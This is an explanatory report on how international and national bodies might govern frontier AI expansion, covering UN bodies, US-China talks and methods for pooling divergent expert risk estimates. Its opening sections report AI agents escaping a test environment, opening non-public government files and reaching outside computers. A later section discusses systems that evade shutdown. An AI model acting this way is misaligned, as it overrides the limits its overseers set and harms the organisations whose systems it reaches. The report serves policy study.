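# International governance of frontier AI deployment: how a world council or national bodies should decide on expansion when the experts disagree

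## What is to be decided, and who can decide it today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write, program, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long computer tasks on their own. A few companies build them, most of them American or Chinese. The systems have grown more powerful faster than their makers or anyone else has learned to establish whether that growth is safe, and specialists' estimates of the danger differ by factors of a hundred or more. The international governance of frontier AI consists of the bodies, rules and agreements through which states try to manage this situation together.

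The decision is whether to permit expansion, meaning any step that makes powerful AI more capable or more widely used. Some proposals would give this decision to a council, an international body of states with power to allow, limit or refuse such steps. No such council exists. Companies currently decide for themselves, and national governments occasionally intervene. How much a public body could still control depends a good deal on which step a company is about to take.

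### Five kinds of expansion

A developer can expand AI by training a larger model, using it inside the company, releasing it to the public, widening access to it or giving it more freedom to act. Permission for one need not include permission for the others.

A training run uses data and computing power to produce a model, often over several months. More computing power usually yields a more capable model, but the developer learns what the model can do only by testing it. Engineers then use the model internally to work on software, experiments and the development of its successor, while outsiders may not know that it exists. Release makes the model available to customers. Access can then widen in stages, from a few vetted institutions to every subscriber, or from a version that refuses dangerous requests to one that answers them. The developer or customer can also give the model autonomy,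 making it an agent, by supplying passwords, software tools, internet access, or permission to work for hours without a human approving each action.

Several of the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 happened during testing, before any customer had the systems, although public debate tends to focus on release. Biometric Update describes three in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not touched sensitive personal data. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported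 that its systems had reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. A regulator whose powers began at release would have had no decision to make in any of these cases.

The incidents also show why autonomy should be decided separately, since the same model would have reached nobody if it had been kept off the network. Federico Fusco, a researcher at Alfaisal University, concludes in a 16 November paper described by Biometric Update that a risk rating should cover the model as the developer will deploy it, including its tools and permissions. He also concludes that the developer should repeat the rating after an update or a failure of the safeguards. On that view, a certificate for the model alone would be out of date as soon as somebody gave the model new passwords.

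### What a developer can take back

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can host the model on its own computers and let customers send requests to it, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

A case from June 2026 gives some idea of how withdrawal works in practice. The US government, worried by a report that users could get around a safeguard, directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. The order stopped foreign nationals from using the models, but it also cut off far more people than the government had targeted.

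If a public body wrongly lets a company host a dangerous model, it can later withdraw permission, which stops the damage from growing but does not undo what users have already done with the model. If it wrongly lets the company publish the weights, the decision cannot be reversed. A wrong refusal can be reversed in either case, although people lose whatever benefits the model would have brought in the meantime. A body that doubts its own evidence therefore has good reason to decide on hosting and publication separately. This distinction depends on security, because a hosted model cannot be recalled either once someone has stolen its weights.

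Fusco adds that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat to everyone else before any crime or reportable incident occurs, so a rule triggered by an incident takes effect too late. He proposes confidential notification to a regulator, a risk assessment, mitigation and graded access, but not a licence for every release. He would impose these duties only where there is both serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure, because broad requirements before release would burden small developers and hold up legitimate security research.

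AI companies already run graded access schemes. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing open advanced capabilities to users who have proved their identity, monitor what they do and can revoke their access. Each company sets its own criteria for whom to trust. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued in November that a government buying a laboratory's models should also be able to cut them off in an emergency. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which allAfrica republished from the UN's news service, quotes her as saying that "it has to be a condition of the sale". Such a clause can work while users reach the model through a supplier, but it would do little about copies of published weights already running in the country.

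### Four roles, and who fills them

Public bodies can do four things about expansion. They can assess what a system can do and how dangerous it might be, recommend a course of action, make a legally binding decision on whether a step may go ahead, and enforce that decision through inspections, orders and penalties. Anyone may disregard an assessment or a recommendation without breaking a rule. News reports about "global AI governance" often fail to distinguish these functions, which makes the existing institutions look stronger than they are.

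The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

| Body | Assess | Recommend | Decide | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (United Nations) | Yes, for all governments | Only indirectly, through its findings | No | No |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations) | No | Governments discuss and may reach shared views | No | No |
| US-China dialogue on AI | The two sides plan to exchange testing practice | Possible between the two governments | No announced power | No |
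| National governments and regulators, and the European Commission | Some can, with very unequal means | Yes | Yes, for their own territory or market | Yes, within the same limits |
| Developers | Yes, of their own models | To governments and to each other | Yes, on every step that no law forbids | Over their own systems, including withdrawal of hosted models |

The General Assembly set up the panel and the Dialogue together in August 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reports that the first Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. According to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, 111 of the countries were joining a discussion of AI for the first time. The Dialogue gave more countries a voice, but it has no power over any company, and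 its next session is not until May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the creation of both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that member states can next review their mandates in 2027 or 2028, and that he expects no material change before then. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, says the power to slow AI lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

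The UN Security Council can impose binding measures on states when it finds a threat to international peace, and in principle it could decide that AI poses one. But the United States and China can each veto its measures, so it could act only on something both already accepted.

The table omits technical standards bodies because they write specifications but cannot make them binding. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is working on how an agent should identify itself and what records it must leave behind. Its engineers can specify these things precisely, but national governments decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalty is, and their rules differ widely. The US federal process for frontier models is voluntary, while California and the European Union impose binding duties.

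### Bridgetown and the General Assembly

In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI, compared with five in 2022, according to the Assembly president's count, reported in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

The UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. There, Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do these things alone. On the last point, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that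 rich countries have some 500 teams for responding to digital incidents and low-income countries have six.

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes Gill as saying of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation"; countries would use it to build their own safety institutions. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* notes that the hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal without firm funding, and the newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so nearly all of his year will fall under a successor, to whom he can only recommend the subject.

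The next meeting is on 15 December, when the General Assembly plans to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI. The plenary is intended to gather political support ahead of the Dialogue in May and, being informal, will not adopt rules.

A vote held just after Bridgetown indicates how divided the membership is. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release; Russian outlets report 42. Either way, fewer than half of the delegations taking part voted for it. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports that China, India and Brazil were in favour, while the United States and the European Union objected.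 The full Assembly takes up the draft in December.

The dispute behind those 79 votes was largely about sharing technology, so they don't show support for slowing AI down. The draft affirms the UN's role as a place to discuss civilian AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) explains that its sponsors want wider access for developing countries and no monopoly for a few firms and states. Many governments are at least as afraid of being left without AI as of being harmed by it. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expressed both worries, saying that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" and that it needed to spread faster in the global South. A world council with one vote per state could well be keener on some kinds of expansion than its supporters among safety researchers would like.

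A smaller group of governments has gone further. On 21 September the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* with 22 leaders' signatures; by 20 November, Gill counted 32 states and the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories ask developers for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to do the work. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, but would only convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards five days later, which would leave open whether an international body or national governments would handle enforcement.

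### Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China, which host most frontier developers, announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a line of communication for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' official texts, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

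The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave some details in November, before a further meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", keep human judgment in command and warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Comparable tests would at least let the two governments argue about the same measurements, and an early warning could keep an accident from looking like an attack. But neither government has announced any limit on training, release or access. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would require a warning or what each side would have to tell the other.

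Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had reached another understanding in Shenzhen, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. His account is the basis for this claim. The American broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and at the end of November Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had said how it would work. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent saw no contradiction between the understanding and the restrictions. He told Reuters that American laboratories had to keep their lead, in comments which The Straits Times carried in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

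Trump has declared the United States opposed to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In September, the American delegate told the Security Council that the United States rejects global governance of AI development and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations.

Beijing's position is less clear. CNews reports that in the same debate the Chinese side called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused certain major powers of wanting to preserve their superiority through monopoly. Xi has spoken of keeping AI under human control. But Beijing has not publicly offered to slow its own laboratories. It did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call, and its agreed text with Washington contains no such commitment. A sceptic will say that China favours restraint chiefly for whoever is ahead. Beijing might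 also accept mutual limits if Washington proposed them, but there is no way to tell because Washington has not done so.

### The developers on pace

The demand to slow down has come from inside the industry. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", by which he meant slowing development, but not halting it, until safety work and independent oversight catch up. On stage in San Francisco three days later, he argued that companies should first examine their own practices, then agree on common standards, and then extend those standards through international cooperation. He said present uses draw on only 5 to 10 percent of AI's potential value, so the business could keep growing in the meantime (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea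 without helping to work out the details. Altman also told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip maker Nvidia, spoke at the same event and disagreed with nearly all of it. He argued that safety was an engineering problem, that companies could hold back products they had not shown to be safe, and that no new law was necessary. In an interview, he said, "We should go as fast as we can irrespective of anybody else" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*). In August he had still advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*), but by September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Huang resigned on 12 November. His interim successor, Colette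 Kress, has promised to continue Nvidia's work in AI, and Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) quotes the board's chair as expecting the product plans to proceed without interruption.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also favours continued investment and rapid development, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. But on 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay saying that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", but does not ask for a slowdown in the passages that VOA quotes.

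Commercial interest explains some of this, though probably less than each camp says of the other. Nvidia earned $89 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue from data centres in the quarter to July, and it would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. A general slowdown would spare Amodei and Altman the risk of slowing alone while rivals caught up. That is a reason to look closely at what they propose, but it is also why competitors who want a common limit usually need someone else to impose it. Oweke complains that the laboratories have called on governments to band together and then "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI.

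## What the experts disagree about, and what happens when their estimates are combined

The heads of the AI companies disagree about how dangerous their products are. Jensen Huang has put the risk at zero, while Dario Amodei has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A public body would want to hear from specialists with less money at stake, but they disagree too, partly because they answered different questions.

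### One figure, several disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows that the estimates depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1 percent and 10 percent. The 10 percent is therefore conditional on rapid progress and is not the panel's overall estimate of the risk. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents reached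 Hugging Face in July, so its figures do not reflect that incident.

The superforecasters on the panel considered smaller disasters more likely than the experts did. They gave a 70 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62 percent and the general public gave 35 percent.

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 percent a year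 earlier. The mean was higher, at 18.3 percent, because a quarter of respondents gave 25 percent or more. The answers date from December 2024, almost two years before publication, and the sample probably contains too few people from the frontier companies, which now publish little at those venues.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about an earlier round, argues that the question's framing encourages extreme answers and that the preoccupation with extinction distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that they used four wordings in 2023 and got a median of 5 percent on three of them and 10 percent on the other. They add that 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. That is a fair answer about wording and drop-out, but it does not address the nine in ten who never replied to the later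 round. Wording also still makes some difference. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in the journal version of the 2023 results, report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Wording matters far more for dates. In the latest round, researchers put even odds on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but on every occupation being automated only by 2098. The two achievements sound nearly identical, and the organisers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. The institute's panel used another definition, under which AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if that happens, gave 2050 as the midpoint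 of the likely dates (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

The word "catastrophe" is just as elastic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 experts in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business went on as usual, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count. With pragmatic countermeasures, the number of such risks fell to five. Meanwhile Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, gave a greater than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade, in a post that the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes. So the figure of about 10 percent now stands for at least four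 different things:

| Who gave it | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on the institute's panel, assuming rapid progress | AI causes more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| Median researcher in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% |
| Experts in the Delphi study, for each of 18 risks | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% |
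| Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that fears of extinction are misplaced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares much of LeCun's doubt about the models, yet has called for an international AI agency since 2023.

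### What eight weeks of argument changed

If experts disagree because they have never listened to each other properly, a council could bring them together to talk. The institute tried something close to this in April and May 2023, when it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried specialists. All 22 considered whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines this as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

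The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Outside events caused part of even this small change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited policymakers' and the public's new attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics', and misunderstanding does not explain much of that gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

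The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a sceptic who puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1 percent and gives some warning sign a 20 percent chance of appearing. She would raise her estimate to 3.37 percent if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.41 percent if it did not. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates must average to her present 1 percent, because otherwise she should change her estimate today.

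One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would make them more worried. The worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years of progress produced no such finding. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. The escape to Hugging Face is related evidence, although breaking out of a test environment demonstrates less than surviving independently would.

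Most of the disagreement concerned what happens after 2030. Both groups expected AI to exceed humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They differed over how often AI systems would acquire goals that endanger humanity, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. Their estimates were close for a wider range of terrible outcomes over a thousand years, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the worried.

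The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the different starting points behind this disagreement. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The exercise cannot show how all experts would behave, because it had only 22 participants and the worried group was recruited largely through the effective altruism movement. But it does cast doubt on whether a council could wait for discussion to produce agreement.

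### Four kinds of disagreement

An expert who says "this is too dangerous to release" may be making four claims at once. A deciding body has reason to separate them, because the expert is trained to judge only some of them.

Some disagreements concern facts that a test could settle, such as whether a model can find unknown flaws in banking software or whether it tries to prevent its own shutdown. In April 2026 the institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If others can check their work, the people who design and run such tests have much more authority on these questions than an eminent scientist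 who has not tested the model.

Experts also hold different causal theories of how AI will develop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by Bengio, describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years' worth of AI progress would soon take only two. The median was 20 percent among AI forecasting specialists and 8 percent among superforecasters, but forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent for a world in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Establishing a testable fact can therefore bring rival theories closer, but it can't replace them. Each group of experts has authority over only part of the theory: AI researchers know the technology, economists know how businesses adopt machines, and forecasters know how often dramatic predictions fail.

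People who agree on every forecast may still disagree about values, such as how much a cure found five years earlier is worth, or whether present discrimination deserves attention before a possible extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the question about AI displacing humans came with a note that not all participants would regard this as bad. An ethicist can expose a contradiction in someone's position, and an economist can estimate what a delay would cost, but neither has more right than other citizens to decide what matters.

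The remaining disagreement is about acceptable risk. Scher and colleagues, who belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt, write that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and point out that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely. One sceptic in the collaboration went further and saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of most of humanity dying, because both were far too high. That sceptic disagreed with the worried group about the probability but quite possibly agreed with it about what to do. Specialists can report what risks aviation or nuclear power tolerates, but the public's representatives should decide whether the public should bear a comparable risk for the benefits of AI.

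*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Their answer combines forecasts with judgments about values and tolerable risk. It deserves attention as evidence of how seriously people in the field take the danger, but it cannot replace a political decision.

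### How a layman can choose between two experts

A minister may still face two experts, one who says 0.1 percent and one who says 20 percent, on a question where expertise does matter. She cannot judge their reasons directly, because she lacks the knowledge that makes them experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether someone in her position could still have grounds for trusting one expert over the other. He named five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

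A listener who cannot follow every premise may still notice that one expert answers objections while the other evades them. Goldman considered this indirect evidence of competence, though a quick and confident speaker can give the same impression. Such evidence is little help to the minister here, because the two sides in the adversarial collaboration answered each other for eight weeks and understood each other well.

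Goldman observed that additional experts add weight to a view only if they have judged at least partly for themselves. A thousand followers who repeat a teacher's opinion are no better evidence than the teacher alone. Hinton, Hubinger and others who say 10 percent know each other's work, and 10 is a round number, which may partly explain why they agree. In the AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. This is good evidence that worry extends well beyond a few campaigners, but it does not provide hundreds of independent estimates. Bommasani argued in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), before the UN created its scientific panel, that the field of AI has ways to produce and summarise evidence but no established process for forming a scientific consensus.

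Third parties usually assess expertise through prizes and degrees. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, so it is no reason to trust one of them over the others. Building neural networks is also a different skill from predicting what societies will do with them. Superforecasters have a credential for prediction, but most have none in AI.

Financial interests are easier for a layman to understand, but here they could bias the experts in several directions. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of frontier laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says they are at least 10 percent.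 Their colleague Mary Phuong invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. An employee who calls the employer's product potentially lethal speaks against one commercial interest, but the warning also advertises the product's power. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously. Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff suggested worried participants. These interests don't show that anyone is wrong. Because both camps have them, the minister can use them mainly as a reason to discount unsupported claims. The selection of experts deserves the same suspicion, since Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts.

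Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. A layman who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the eclipse comes when predicted. AI forecasts have had a modest test of this kind. In 2022 the institute collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3 percent, and domain experts at 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

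The wider results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* weaken this apparent support for the worried. Both groups expected too much of green technology, the experts more than the superforecasters, and their accuracy across all questions was nearly identical. Neither group did better than a simple rule that assumed no change. Most importantly for the minister, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with how high they put the risks by 2100.

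### Three estimates and two averages

If the minister cannot choose an expert, she can try to combine them. Suppose three experts, asked about the same catastrophe over the same period, answer 0.1 percent, 5 percent and 30 percent. The obvious method is the plain average, which specialists call the linear pool. With n experts whose probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the pooled probability P is:

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

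Here that is (0.1 + 5 + 30) / 3, or 11.7 percent.

The other common method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. It multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

P = O / (1 + O)

The three experts' odds are about 0.0010, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Their geometric mean is 0.0283, which corresponds to a probability of about 2.7 percent. From the same estimates, one formula produces a risk more than four times as large as the other.

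The results differ because the plain average depends on differences in percentage points, while the geometric mean depends on ratios. The lowest estimate is closer to the middle one than the highest is in percentage points, but further away in ratios, since its odds are about 53 times smaller than the middle estimate's and the highest estimate's odds are only 8 times larger. If the lowest expert lowers her estimate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, the average stays at 11.7 percent, but the geometric mean halves to 1.3 percent. An expert who follows Huang and says zero brings the geometric mean to zero whatever the others believe. The plain average is instead vulnerable to high estimates. If one of three experts says 90 percent, it is at least 30 percent whatever the other two say.

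The plain average is best justified when the experts hold rival theories, one of which is right, and the body considers each theory equally likely. Probability theory then requires the body to add up a third of each estimate. The geometric mean suits experts who are estimating the same thing with errors that multiply, for example when one estimate is five times too high and another is ten times too low. It also gives more consistent results when new evidence arrives. Suppose a test result multiplies every expert's odds by four. The geometric mean then rises to 10.2 percent, whether the body pools the estimates before or after the experts update. The plain average gives 27 percent if the experts update first and about 35 percent if the body pools first.

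Forecasters use geometric means in practice. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, combined estimates of 10, 2 and 0.8 percent for an accidental biological or chemical disaster into 2.6 percent; the plain average would have been 4.3. Another option is the median, which is 5 percent in the three-expert example. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the forecasts of individual participants. But those questions had answers within a few years, and the result does not show which formula is best for rare catastrophes.

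For AI, the rival-theories justification fits better than random error around a common answer, because the adversarial collaboration found that the two groups held different views of the world, which discussion barely changed. That favours the plain average, if the body gives the theories equal weight. For the two groups' final medians, 0.12 and 20 percent, that average is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent. A body that publishes either number should also publish the formula and the original estimates, because whoever chooses the formula can change the result without changing any expert's mind.

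A single number also hides how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and the other half came from uncertainty within each expert's own answers.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Equal weights are hard to defend if some experts are demonstrably better than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this problem and described it in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Analysts have since used it for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where people must make decisions before they have complete data.

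The organiser first gives the experts test questions from their field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, about 18 true answers should fall between the low and high values. If only 10 do, the expert is overconfident. The method turns this comparison into a calibration score. It also gives an information score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, because a range from zero to a billion would nearly always contain the truth but be useless.

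An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff receive no weight. The organiser then takes a weighted average of the experts' answers to the real question. Institutions sometimes find the method uncomfortable because it can leave a famous scientist with no influence. But it gives more weight to experts who estimate well, provided that skill on the test questions carries over to the real one.

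Nobody can check that condition for AI catastrophes, because there are no past superintelligences on which to score the experts, and nobody would be alive to score them after an extinction. The organiser can instead ask the experts about next year's test results, the number of serious incidents or the cost of cybercrime, and performance weights make sense for decisions that depend on such things. Extending those weights to forecasts for 2100 assumes a connection between short-term and long-term forecasting that researchers looked for in the 2022 tournament and did not find.

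The pooled estimate would depend heavily on the choice of weights. If the organiser gave the calmest of the three experts a weight of 60 percent, the middle one 30 and the most worried 10, the pooled probability would be 4.6 percent. With the weights reversed, it would be 19.5 percent. More of the tournament's questions, and most of those from the adversarial collaboration, will have answers in 2030. The institute leaves open whether the group that is right about 2030 should have more influence over the estimate for 2100.

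## How an advisory body turns disagreement into a recommendation

Governments usually ask an advisory body to turn experts' estimates into a text they can use. Such a body assesses evidence or makes recommendations but does not make the decision. Two bodies with the same members could give a council quite different advice, depending on whether they vote, how they treat dissenters and who has to approve the wording. The United Nations has recently made these choices for AI. Climate scientists and American drug regulators made them decades ago, and a council could learn from their experience.

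### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may explain what a measure would probably achieve but may not tell governments to adopt it. The panel may not deal with military AI. It reviews existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test a model or demand documents from a company.

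The Secretary-General invited applications and proposed the members. According to the Inquirer, he chose from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, none could work for the UN, and all had to disclose interests that might affect their impartiality. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Most are AI experts. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace laureate, as co-chairs.

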